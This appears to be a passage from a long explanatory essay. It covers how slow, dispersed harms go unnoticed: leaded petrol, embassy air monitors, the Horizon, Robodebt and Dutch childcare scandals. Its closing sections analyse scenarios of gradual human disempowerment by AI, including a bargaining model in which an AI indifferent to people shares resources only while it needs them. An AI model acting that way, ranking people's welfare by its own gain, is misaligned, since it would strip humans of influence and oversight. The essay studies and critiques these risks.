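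No parent could notice a difference of four and a half points in one child. But if a population's average fell from 100 to 95.5, with the usual spread of scores, the share of people scoring below 70 would almost double, from 2.3 to 4.5 percent.

Needleman's study couldn't prove that lead caused the difference, because poorer children might have more lead in their bodies and also score lower for other reasons. He had adjusted for several of those reasons, but critics thought he hadn't done enough. In the early 1990s, two psychologists who had been expert witnesses on the lead industry's side accused him of misconduct. Reviewers found mistakes in his work but no misconduct. By then, studies that followed children from birth had also linked low levels of lead to lower scores.

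Blood tests helped to trace the lead to petrol. In a national health survey, Americans' average blood lead fell by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in lead sold in petrol. Food and paint were also sources, but changes in them were unlikely to match the petrol figures so well. The Reagan administration had been considering looser limits on lead in petrol, but in 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened them.

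By that time the United States had been removing lead from petrol for a decade, at first largely to protect catalytic converters. Carmakers were fitting these to reduce severe smog in cities, and lead ruins them, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* notes that lead in Arctic snow fell rapidly after 1975. The first large reduction in children's exposure to lead was therefore partly a side effect of protecting the converters.

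The EPA was also trying to limit lead on health grounds. It paid the National Research Council for an independent assessment, but several people who worked on it had ties to the oil and lead industries. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts that the EPA didn't rely on the resulting 1972 report, but that the lead industry used it to tell the public there was no health concern. Manufacturers then challenged the EPA's limits in court. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm, which made it harder for companies to gain time by demanding more studies.

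Even then, older cars kept using leaded petrol. According to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, petrol contained about 2.2 grams of lead per gallon before 1970, while leaded petrol contained about 1.0 gram in 1981 and less than 0.1 in 1987. Americans bought 89 billion gallons in 1970, when the population was 203 million. At 2.2 grams a gallon, that is almost a kilogram of lead per person that year. The hair samples confirm that exposure then fell drastically, although some of the decline in Utah's Salt Lake Valley must be due to the closure of its smelters.

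Worldwide use of leaded petrol peaked in the 1970s and 1980s, after Patterson had shown that lead levels were unnatural and while Needleman was studying their effects. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

### Tweeting the air quality

Nobody can isolate the effect of measuring lead, because so many studies, lawsuits and new cars were involved. Air monitors at American embassies provide a better test.

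In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed a monitor and began tweeting hourly readings of PM2.5, particles small enough to enter the lungs and bloodstream. Eric Zou, an environmental economist who grew up in Shanghai, recalls in NPR's *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (2026) that people often mistook smog for fog. In November 2010 the embassy's account described the air as "Crazy Bad", a label its developers had written as a joke because they never expected to need it. Chinese citizens began demanding cleaner air, and the government later published an air quality plan and expanded its own monitoring.

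Beijing alone can't show what the monitor achieved, because too much else was changing in China. But the State Department later put monitors in many other cities at different times, and Jha and La Nauze (2022) used this in *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*. Satellites had been observing the air before the monitors arrived, so they could compare changes in cities that got one with changes in cities that didn't. If PM2.5 fell by five micrograms per cubic meter in cities with monitors and by two in cities without, they would attribute the remaining three to the monitors.

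They estimate that the monitors reduced PM2.5 by two to four micrograms per cubic meter. Hasan and Myllyvirta report in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* that the data covered 466 cities, 50 of them with embassy monitors, and that the effect grew over time. In the median city, the cleaner air prevented at least 303 premature deaths a year if it reached only people within 10 kilometers of the embassy, and up to 895 if it reached everyone.

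The State Department didn't choose the cities at random. If it favored places where people were already worried about smog, pollution might have fallen there anyway. Jha and La Nauze also found that American diplomats' hardship pay fell after a city got a monitor, as it should if the air improved. But in an article for Devex, Root notes that the State Department used the readings to help set the pay, so the pay could have fallen simply because a measurement replaced a pessimistic guess.

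The study doesn't show exactly why publishing the readings helped. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that internet searches for terms like "air quality" rose after an embassy began tweeting the readings, which suggests that residents noticed. La Nauze thinks residents may have campaigned, American officials may have put implicit pressure on local ones, or people may have changed their own behavior. Residents may also have trusted the embassy because it had no reason to falsify the figures.

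The economists estimate that the monitors saved the median embassy about $34,000 a year in hardship pay and cost less than $10,000 a year. But a high-quality monitor can cost more than $130,000 a year to operate, according to *Air quality indicators* (Achanta and Aung, 2025). At that price, the savings in hardship pay would not cover the monitor's cost, though the health benefits would still exceed it many times over.

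### After the readings disappeared

On March 4, 2025, the State Department told its embassies to stop publishing air quality data, though the monitors kept running. CBS News' *State Department suspends reporting air quality levels* quotes a spokesman who blamed "funding constraints" and a former official who called the cost "trivial".

Residents and scientists lost the data at once. Hasan and Myllyvirta count six countries left with no air quality monitoring. Elsewhere, people had used the embassy's readings to calibrate cheap sensors, which are less reliable on their own. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Paulson Kasereka, who runs an environmental nonprofit, told Root that his team could no longer calibrate its data. Achanta and Aung had used embassy data to study air pollution in five Indian cities during the pandemic lockdown. A journal accepted their paper but withdrew the acceptance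 because readers could no longer get the raw data.

Pollution seems to have increased as well. Zoey Yiyuan Zhou, a climate researcher at Columbia University, and her colleagues used satellites to study 46 cities before and after the shutdown. NPR reports that they found no significant trend in the 300 days beforehand. Three to four months afterwards, the satellite measure of pollution had risen by about 30 percent, which the researchers estimate corresponds to only about 4 percent more PM2.5.

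In a city with 50 micrograms per cubic meter, a 4 percent increase is two micrograms, at the low end of the improvement Jha and La Nauze found. It would be surprising if a benefit that had grown for ten years disappeared in four months. The increase was largest in Southeast Asia, so something else that happened there that year could explain part of it. But pollution rose more in cities with fewer alternative monitors, as we would expect if losing the data caused the increase.

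Pollution later fell again somewhat, and the researchers don't know why. Zhou suspects that individuals and local governments had begun to provide other data. The University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC, pays for monitors in places that lack them. EPIC's *382 organizations in 83 countries apply to drive national-level policy change* reports that 76 percent of applicants proposed work in countries that had lost an embassy monitor. In September 2026, the State Department said it was restoring public reporting but gave no date.

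### A cause of death in London

Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with severe asthma, lived near a busy road in south London. She died after an asthma attack on February 15, 2013. Chambers and Partners reports that the first inquest, in 2014, focused on her medical care, although it found that "something in the air" might have triggered the attack.

Her mother, Rosamund, campaigned for a new inquest. Stephen Holgate, an asthma specialist, compared Ella's hospital admissions with air pollution readings taken near her home and found a striking association. The High Court quashed the first inquest in May 2019. In December 2020, the coroner Philip Barlow concluded that Ella had died of asthma and that excessive air pollution had contributed. Britain's Royal College of Physicians says this was the first time anyone in the country had air pollution listed as a cause of death.

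Government advisers had already estimated that air pollution had an effect equivalent to between 28,000 and 36,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom, but their estimate didn't identify any individual victims. Barlow could link Ella's death to air pollution because the test at an inquest is whether something made more than a minimal contribution to a death, which is easier to show than the doubled risk that some courts require for compensation. He also had readings from a monitor about a mile from her home. Without a monitor nearby, her family might never have learned more than that there was "something in the air".

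The government immediately responded by mentioning a plan it already had. Defra's *Inquest into the death of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah* (2020), published by the environment department on the day of the conclusion, refers to £3.8 billion for cleaner transport and tackling nitrogen dioxide. In April 2021, Barlow issued a report on preventing future deaths. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Adoo-Kissi-Debrah Inquest* (2021) lists his three concerns as the lack of legally binding targets, poor public information and inadequate training for doctors.

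In 2023 the government set a binding target for England to reduce PM2.5 to ten micrograms per cubic meter by 2040, 27 years after Ella died. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended ten as the limit until 2021, when it lowered the figure to five.

### Turbines near Memphis

A monitor in the wrong place can also give false reassurance. In Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis, gas turbines power Colossus 2, an AI data center owned by SpaceXAI. Mississippi treats the turbines as temporary, so their operator doesn't need a power plant permit or the continuous emissions monitoring that a permanent plant at the same site must have.

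In the preprint *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide above the site. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within five kilometers of the turbines rose, relative to surrounding areas, by about half of its earlier average level. The increase was the most unusual among 656 urban locations in the country, and it was larger when more turbines were on site. The satellites detected no increase above the nearest recently active official nitrogen dioxide monitor, which was 25 kilometers away, so an official who relied on that monitor could have concluded that nothing had changed.

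About 116,000 people live where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Around three-quarters of them are Black, and two-thirds live across the state line in Tennessee, whose government didn't authorize the turbines. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 premature deaths a year. The estimate rises to 6.0 with a different air quality model, or to about 8.5 with the original model and a more recent study of how particles affect mortality. About half of the 4.4 deaths would occur more than 150 kilometers from the turbines.

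They value the damage at $49 million a year, or about $11 million per death. Jha and La Nauze put the annual benefit of an embassy monitor at $127 million for at least 303 deaths avoided, or roughly $420,000 per death. The $420,000 is approximate because it is one median divided by another, and the two medians may come from different cities. But most of the gap probably comes from the common practice of valuing lives by local income. The leaked World Bank memo used similar reasoning to argue for sending pollution to poor countries.

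Most of the world's air pollution monitors are where pollution does the least damage. Europe, the United States and Canada account for 3.7 percent of the years of life lost to air pollution but have 60.1 percent of the monitors, according to EPIC (2025). They have almost 40 times as many monitors per year of life lost as the rest of the world. Health Policy Watch reports that more than a third of countries have no government monitoring, which leaves nearly a billion people without official readings. Volunteers and cheap sensors fill some of the gap, and in 56 countries they supply the only real-time data, according to Air Quality News.

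### Four million deaths or eight?

Unlike Barlow, who counted deaths one at a time, researchers estimate the number of deaths from air pollution. They start by estimating how much pollution people breathe, then use earlier health studies to work out how much it raises their risk of dying. They convert this relative risk into the share of deaths to attribute to pollution, using the same formula that gave 29 percent for the chemical plant.

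The estimate of deaths due to pollution is very sensitive to the relative risk. In a city with 10,000 deaths a year, a relative risk of 1.08 means that pollution causes about 740 of them, while a relative risk of 1.16 means it causes about 1,380. Health studies can easily disagree by that much, especially about very polluted cities, since most of the evidence comes from richer countries with cleaner air.

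Published totals differ partly because some count only deaths from outdoor air pollution, while the larger ones generally also include deaths from indoor cooking and heating smoke. Jha and La Nauze open their paper with the outdoor figure, "over 4 million" premature deaths a year. The Independent's *Scientists around the globe raise concerns* gives the WHO's figure of about 7 million. Jha told the University of Queensland (2022) that poor air quality causes one in nine deaths, which would be more than 6 million a year.

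But estimates for outdoor air alone also differ by a factor of two. The WHO attributes 4.2 million deaths to it in 2019. In the medical journal BMJ in 2023, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues estimated 8.3 million for the same year, with a margin of error from 5.6 to 11.2 million. They used a different relationship between pollution and risk, and they counted deaths from all diseases, while the WHO counts only deaths from a few diseases with well-established links to pollution.

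A company that wanted to delay a new limit could point to this disagreement and ask the government to wait for better data. Sometimes that is reasonable. If a cheap test can show which of two factories is poisoning a river, it makes sense to run the test before closing either. But if a government would tighten its limits whether pollution kills four million people or eight million, it has no reason to wait for researchers to agree on the number.

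## Why did harm from faulty computer systems go unheeded for years?

Helped by computers, public bodies in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands spent years demanding money from people who owed none of it or only a fraction. Official files already recorded every false debt with a name and an amount, so detecting the harm required no new monitoring, but the files listed the victims as debtors or thieves.

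A demand usually came suddenly to the person who received it. The harm was slow and dispersed only when all the cases were taken together, because they built up over years in different towns. Hardly anyone outside the organizations could see how many there were.

### Horizon

In September 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a company that is now part of Fujitsu. Postmasters run most branches under contract, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should have, so if its figure was too high, money seemed to be missing.

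A bug that came to light in 2015 shows how this could happen. A postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording the receipt of £8,000 in cash when her screen froze. She pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times. Its records now showed that she should have £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short.

Some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon was installed that it could produce false losses, according to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Wyn Williams. Postmasters started complaining almost immediately. Williams found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make such errors, but that the organization "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

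Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office itself prosecuted postmasters and their staff in England and Wales, using Horizon data as evidence of theft or false accounting. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also relied on Horizon data. Williams estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people. About 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. According to their families, thirteen people took their own lives because of Horizon. Williams couldn't establish the cause of each death but considers the connection a real possibility.

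Alan Bates, who ran a Post Office branch in Llandudno, Wales, lost his contract in 2003 after refusing to accept liability for shortfalls. In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published his story and those of six other postmasters, and he and others formed a campaign group. Ten years later, 555 claimants won in the High Court, where Mr Justice Fraser found on December 16, 2019, that bugs in the Post Office's computer system could cause false shortfalls. The Law Gazette quotes him likening the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to his judgment, lists the bugs and the years in which they occurred.

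The claimants had just settled for £58 million, but after lawyers and funders took their share, only about £12 million remained, or a little over £20,000 each. Further government schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people by September 30, 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. These payments averaged roughly £120,000 per person but varied widely. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* gives the standard offers as £75,000 for many people who suffered shortfalls and £600,000 for those wrongly convicted.

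Claimants have waited a long time for this money. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that fixed offers were taking 143 days on average, against a target of 30, and that full assessments took 450 days. Fujitsu has accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute, but LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that by June 2026 the company had not said how much it would pay or when. The inquiry's final report was still unpublished late in 2026. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that detectives had interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects and were preparing files for prosecutors.

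### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. But eligibility for benefits depended on income in each fortnight, which the tax records didn't show. The scheme often filled this gap by dividing a person's annual income equally among the year's 26 fortnights.

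Suppose a student receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. She can earn A$200 a fortnight before her benefit is reduced, and then loses 50 cents of it for each further dollar she earns. She earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit. Then she stops claiming, finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year.

Her annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore assumes that she was earning A$1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefits:

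Supposed overpayment per fortnight = (A$1,000 − A$200) × 0.5 = A$400

Supposed debt = 13 × A$400 = A$5,200

She doesn't owe anything, but to prove it she may need payslips from years earlier, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Averaging works reasonably well when income is steady, but for many people on benefits it isn't. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were particularly likely to be affected because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide.

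The scheme began in 2015, though government lawyers had advised the year before that averaging in this way would be unlawful. It expanded in 2016, and by the end of that year the public was criticizing it heavily, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. In 2017 the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford warned about the averaging. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

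Tribunal members repeatedly struck down debts based on averaged incomes, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes. But these first-level decisions weren't published, so each one helped only the person who had appealed. The government didn't challenge them in a higher court, where a defeat would have been public, and it kept averaging other people's incomes.

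In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Days later, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a local government employee, was invalid. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

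The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. It had heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government had already agreed to refund or cancel the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after lawyers argued that evidence given to the commission justified a larger settlement.

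### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefits in advance and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't show that they had paid their full share, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €11,000 a year and a family receives €10,000 toward it, but the parents pay only €900 of the remaining €1,000. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the authority could reclaim the full €10,000. If it instead reduced the benefit in proportion to what the family spent on childcare, it would reclaim about €91.

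From 2013, a computer model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with high scores. Being a foreign national increased the score. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials weren't told why the model had selected a family. But the all-or-nothing rule didn't come from the model, and investigators also chose groups of parents themselves. In 2014, for example, they suspected an Eindhoven childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it.

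Those families complained, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded that the tax authority had treated them unfairly. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote an internal memo advising it to compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow the advice. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws began investigating in 2018. In October 2019, the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, which it had previously upheld. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

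The victims were disproportionately people with low incomes, single parents and people from migrant families. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognized more than 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses. Palmen was by then the junior minister in charge of compensating them.

### Why nobody saw the pattern

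The delays differed greatly. For the Netherlands, the table counts from the Eindhoven case, though some parents had complained earlier.

| System | First complaints | Court or government accepts the fault | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | About 2000 | December 2019 | About 20 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 | October 2019 | About 5 years |
| Robodebt | 2016 | November 2019 | About 3 years |

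One possible reason for the difference is how quickly victims accumulated. Robodebt reached more than 400,000 people in under four and a half years, or about 1,800 a week. Horizon's 14,000 compensated claimants, spread over twenty years, average about 13 a week across the United Kingdom. People with a robodebt could easily find each other online, while a postmaster in 2001 might never have met another victim. Three cases can't establish that speed was the reason, especially since conceding was probably harder for the Post Office, which would have had to admit that it had sent innocent people to prison.

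Many postmasters later testified that when they called the Post Office's helpline, staff told them nobody else was having these problems. Unlike the Post Office, the postmasters couldn't compare cases. A thousand convictions in about 16 years is more than one a week, and someone looking at the total might have wondered why so many postmasters had apparently started stealing after the computers arrived.

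The cases also produced misleading evidence. Williams thinks many lawyers advised clients to plead guilty to false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison. Their advice may have been sensible for each client, but every guilty plea made Horizon look more reliable. Similarly, if a postmaster used her savings to cover a false shortfall, the accounts balanced and no sign of a dispute remained.

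English law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who wanted to use computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. A postmaster could see that her cash didn't match the figure on the screen, but evidence of a bug would usually have been in Fujitsu's records. In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

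Under Robodebt, people also had to disprove the computer's calculation themselves, and the Dutch tax authority gave some parents files with most of the text blacked out. Some of the disbelief may have been testimonial injustice, particularly toward parents in the Dutch case whom officials suspected because of their nationality. But these rules would have made it hard for anyone to prove a mistake.

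Going to court was a poor option for most people because it could cost far more than paying the money demanded. A private lawyer could easily have cost as much as the average robodebt, which was about A$4,300. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a postmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £25,000, he defended himself without a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs as well, which bankrupted him.

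The government could also end an inconvenient case by dropping the debt. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her robodebt in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, leaving little for a judge to decide. They cancelled Amato's debt too, but they had already taken her tax refund, so she could still ask the court whether they had been entitled to take it.

Shame kept people from looking for others in the same position. Williams describes postmasters who faced abuse from neighbors and became isolated, and some felt forced to move. Even acquittal didn't always help, since newspapers gave it less space than a conviction. Australia's royal commission said Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The effects can last after officials admit the mistake. The Justice Gap reports that 174 people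 hadn't answered letters from Britain's Ministry of Justice about whether to quash their convictions, which a lawyer for claimants attributed to trauma, fear and mistrust.

### Did a television drama change the law?

The postmasters pooled their claims so they could afford to challenge Horizon itself rather than the shortfall at one branch. They still needed investors to fund the case, and the investors took a large part of the settlement. Amato didn't need investors because a public legal aid body represented her. In the Netherlands, journalists and a few members of parliament obtained documents that individual parents couldn't get. In all three countries, somebody had to gather many complaints before officials would treat them as evidence about the system.

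ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* in the first week of January 2024. More than 10 million people watched it, City AM reports. On January 10, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised a law to clear the convicted postmasters, and Parliament passed it on May 24. Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report* says outrage after the drama led to the legislation. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, says more cautiously that the drama "accelerated dramatically" an already long-running fight for justice.

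The High Court had ruled on Horizon four years before the broadcast, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal had quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment. The £600,000 offer for people whose convictions had been overturned dated from September 2023. By the time the drama aired, the public inquiry was under way and a bill to give the government more time to pay compensation was in Parliament. In December 2023, the government's own advisory board on compensation had recommended overturning all the convictions, so the idea didn't come from the drama.

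But the courts were clearing people slowly. By January 2024 they had overturned 93 convictions in just over three years. At that rate, clearing the other 900 or so would have taken about 30 years. Many victims had never appealed, and the new law cleared people without an appeal. The Ministry of Justice had quashed 611 convictions under it by early 2026, according to The Justice Gap.

So the drama probably caused Parliament to clear so many people at once in 2024, although it didn't cause officials to accept that Horizon was faulty. The evidence for its effect on Parliament is mainly the timing. An election was due within a year, and ministers might have adopted the advisory board's proposal anyway. But no government had proposed such a law despite years of reporting since 2009, including television documentaries.

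The drama also seems to have reached some of the victims. In the days after it aired, about 50 more people contacted lawyers. Some of these people had presumably not realized that others had the same story. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police set up a national investigation that May. The response was larger than we would expect from the weak experimental evidence on stories about individual victims. But the drama aired after a judge had settled the facts, and viewers could demand something specific from a particular government. Australia and the Netherlands ended their schemes without a drama.

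### How much can these cases tell us about AI?

The cases show that institutions can ignore a computer's mistakes for years even when the victims complain constantly. They are weaker evidence about what would happen with AI, because the systems were comparatively simple. Anyone who understood the benefit rules could check a robodebt with a calculator. Horizon was a much larger program, but a postmaster could still compare its total with the cash in the safe. The Dutch model is the closest of the three to modern AI, and a parent it selected would have had more difficulty working out why.

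Each system also had an owner whom people could sue, question in parliament or vote out. The Post Office and Fujitsu blamed postmasters for the losses, but it was clear who ran the branches' accounting system and who had supplied it. If hundreds of companies each handed some decisions to AI, and the damage came from all of them together, the people harmed might not know whom to sue.

The losses also fell on individuals and were fairly easy to count. A false debt has an amount, and a court can order the money repaid. Prison, illness and bankruptcy are harder to put a price on, but the victims knew they had been harmed. If people lost influence to AI but kept their income and freedom, they might have no reason to complain.

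The delays in the table may also not be typical, because the table can't include faulty systems that nobody has discovered. Some British postmasters used an earlier accounting program called Capture between 1992 and 2000. The consultancy Kroll didn't conclude until 2024 that it was probably faulty too. In October 2026, the government announced an investigation into other software that postmasters had used before Horizon.

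## Would a gradual loss of human influence to AI be as hard to see?

Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch risk model each did a limited job for one organization. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if AI did most of the work in most organizations, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Nobody can yet check this prediction. But if it is right, people might miss the loss for some of the same reasons that they miss the decline of a fishery.

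### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument starts from the claim that institutions treat people reasonably well partly because they need them. A company needs workers and wage-earning customers. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. A political idea needs people to repeat it, so one that stopped its followers from feeding themselves would tend to die out with them.

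People can therefore influence institutions deliberately, with their votes and money, and also without trying, because an institution that harms the people it relies on gets weaker. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because they depend on people.

AI could end the dependence by making people replaceable. Suppose AI can do an accountant's work for a tenth of the cost. A firm that keeps its accountants out of loyalty has higher costs than its competitors and may eventually go out of business, so most of the surviving firms will be those that replaced people. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressures in government, the arts and companionship.

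Once an institution no longer needs people, it has less reason to look after them. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxing people's wages and spending, and 20 percent from taxing the profits of AI companies. A general strike would threaten most of its income. If the shares later swap, the same strike would threaten only a fifth of it. The government might keep treating its citizens well out of habit or conviction, but neglecting them would put less of its income at risk. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue.

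Finally, losses in one area can speed up losses in the others. People might try to protect jobs with a law requiring a human to approve every loan. Banks that had already saved money by automating could spend some of it lobbying against the law and persuading the public that human approval is slow and unfair. If the law failed, the banks would automate further and have more to spend on the next dispute. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could become effectively irreversible.

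They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". But they mostly explain why people couldn't stop it. The bank's customers might follow every step of the dispute over the loan law and still lose. So the hypothesis could be true even if people saw the loss happening, although they would have even less chance of stopping it if they didn't.

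The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that AI could cause a catastrophe without a single decisive event. She contrasts her view with the philosopher Toby Ord's, that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In her "accumulative" account, smaller harms that people usually treat as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), summarizes her scenario as a combination of manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations that weakens society until it collapses.

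Parts of Kasirzadeh's scenario would be easy to see, because cyberattacks and government collapses happen at particular times. It would be harder to recognize that many separate news stories belonged to one process, much as each British postmaster's case looked like an isolated theft. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never include a collapse to report.

### Would owning the machines be enough?

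Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, makes several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes. One is that people could stop earning wages and still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because more AI is easy to make, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50 percent. People with money would also keep their influence over culture, since they would decide which films, news and ideas to pay for.

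Defenders of the hypothesis reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Today, people who lose their savings can usually go back to work, but people who lived entirely on dividends would have nothing to fall back on. They also think culture shapes what consumers want, so AI systems that produced most culture could change demand as well as meet it.

Officials can also collect money in someone's name without giving that person any say in how to spend it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set the tax rates. But this example partly supports the critics, because English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him in 1649. The royal veto, though, was never abolished. Queen Anne was the last monarch to use it, in 1708, and although it still formally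 exists, no one expects a king to use it.

Davidson finds the hypothesis convincing only if AI is misaligned (doesn't do what people want) or if the process leaves a small group of people in charge. He can't see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses influence despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

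One reply is that the overall result could be bad even if each AI system obeyed its owner perfectly. Every owner might prefer a world in which people kept their jobs, yet tell the AI to replace staff before a competitor did. Parfit's drivers face a similar problem with exhaust fumes. Davidson answers that only a few governments and AI companies would have to agree, and that AI could help them do so. He is probably right that a few dozen people can coordinate more easily than millions of drivers. The disagreement is largely about whether a few dozen people control these institutions, or whether a president or chief executive mostly does what the institution requires.

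Davidson also disputes that handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might decide better on their behalf, as a surgeon does for a patient. This is a fair objection to treating every loss of influence as a harm. But a patient can change surgeons, while Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a loss of influence that people can't reverse.

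For most people, it would make little difference whether power ended up with AI systems or with a few hundred owners, since they would lose their influence either way. But the loss could be much more visible if power went to the owners, because reporters could identify them and write about what each of them did.

### Would AI go on needing people?

Another hope is that AI will always need people, who can then bargain for a good share of what it produces. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines this hope with a model in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources.

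Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. It will still give them resources if it gains by doing so. Let κ be the AI's output per unit of resources when people are helping it, and let θ be the fraction of that productivity it would keep without them. With all the resources and no help, the AI produces κθ. If it gives people a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from the deal only if:

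κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, or *x* < 1 − θ

An AI that would be half as productive without people would give up at most half the resources to keep their help, while one that would be 90 percent as productive would give up at most a tenth. This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, so even an extremely capable AI would give up resources for help it badly needed.

People might not need a very large share of resources, because AI would also make those resources more productive. In Mohseni's model, human well-being is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources people hold and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, *s* was 1 and people held everything (*x* = 1), so they are equally well off whenever *sx* = 1. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before. A deal that leaves them better off than before AI is then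 possible only while θ is below 0.8.

People could also threaten to do damage. If they can destroy a fraction γ of what the AI could produce, the most it will give up rises to 1 − θ + γ. Once the AI no longer needs people (θ = 1), the most they can get is γ. Suppose they can destroy 30 units of output. That is 30 percent when the AI can produce 100 units, which is more than the fifth they need, but only 3 percent when it can produce 1,000.

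Mohseni concludes that as AI grows more capable, people will stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Bargaining guarantees only that they do at least as well as they would if the talks failed. If a conflict with AI would cost them most of what they had, they could rationally accept a peaceful deal that left them worse off than if AI had never existed. But if AI variants that keep more for themselves spread faster than those that care about people, the caring ones will last only while someone reliably penalizes the others.

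Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will stop needing people, and acknowledges that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. The outlook also improves if AI keeps making people more productive. If *s* were 50, people would need only 2 percent of the resources to be as comfortable as before, and the threat worth 3 percent would cover that. But the model measures how well people live, not how much they decide. They could be that comfortable and still have very little influence.

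Mohseni also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people could live on income from their property, under laws that humans and AI both accept. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) identifies a difficulty with using law to restrain AI: AI agents already help to write the law and will surely write more of it. A series of technical amendments that few humans had read closely could weaken a property right that protects people today.

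### Would people put up with it?

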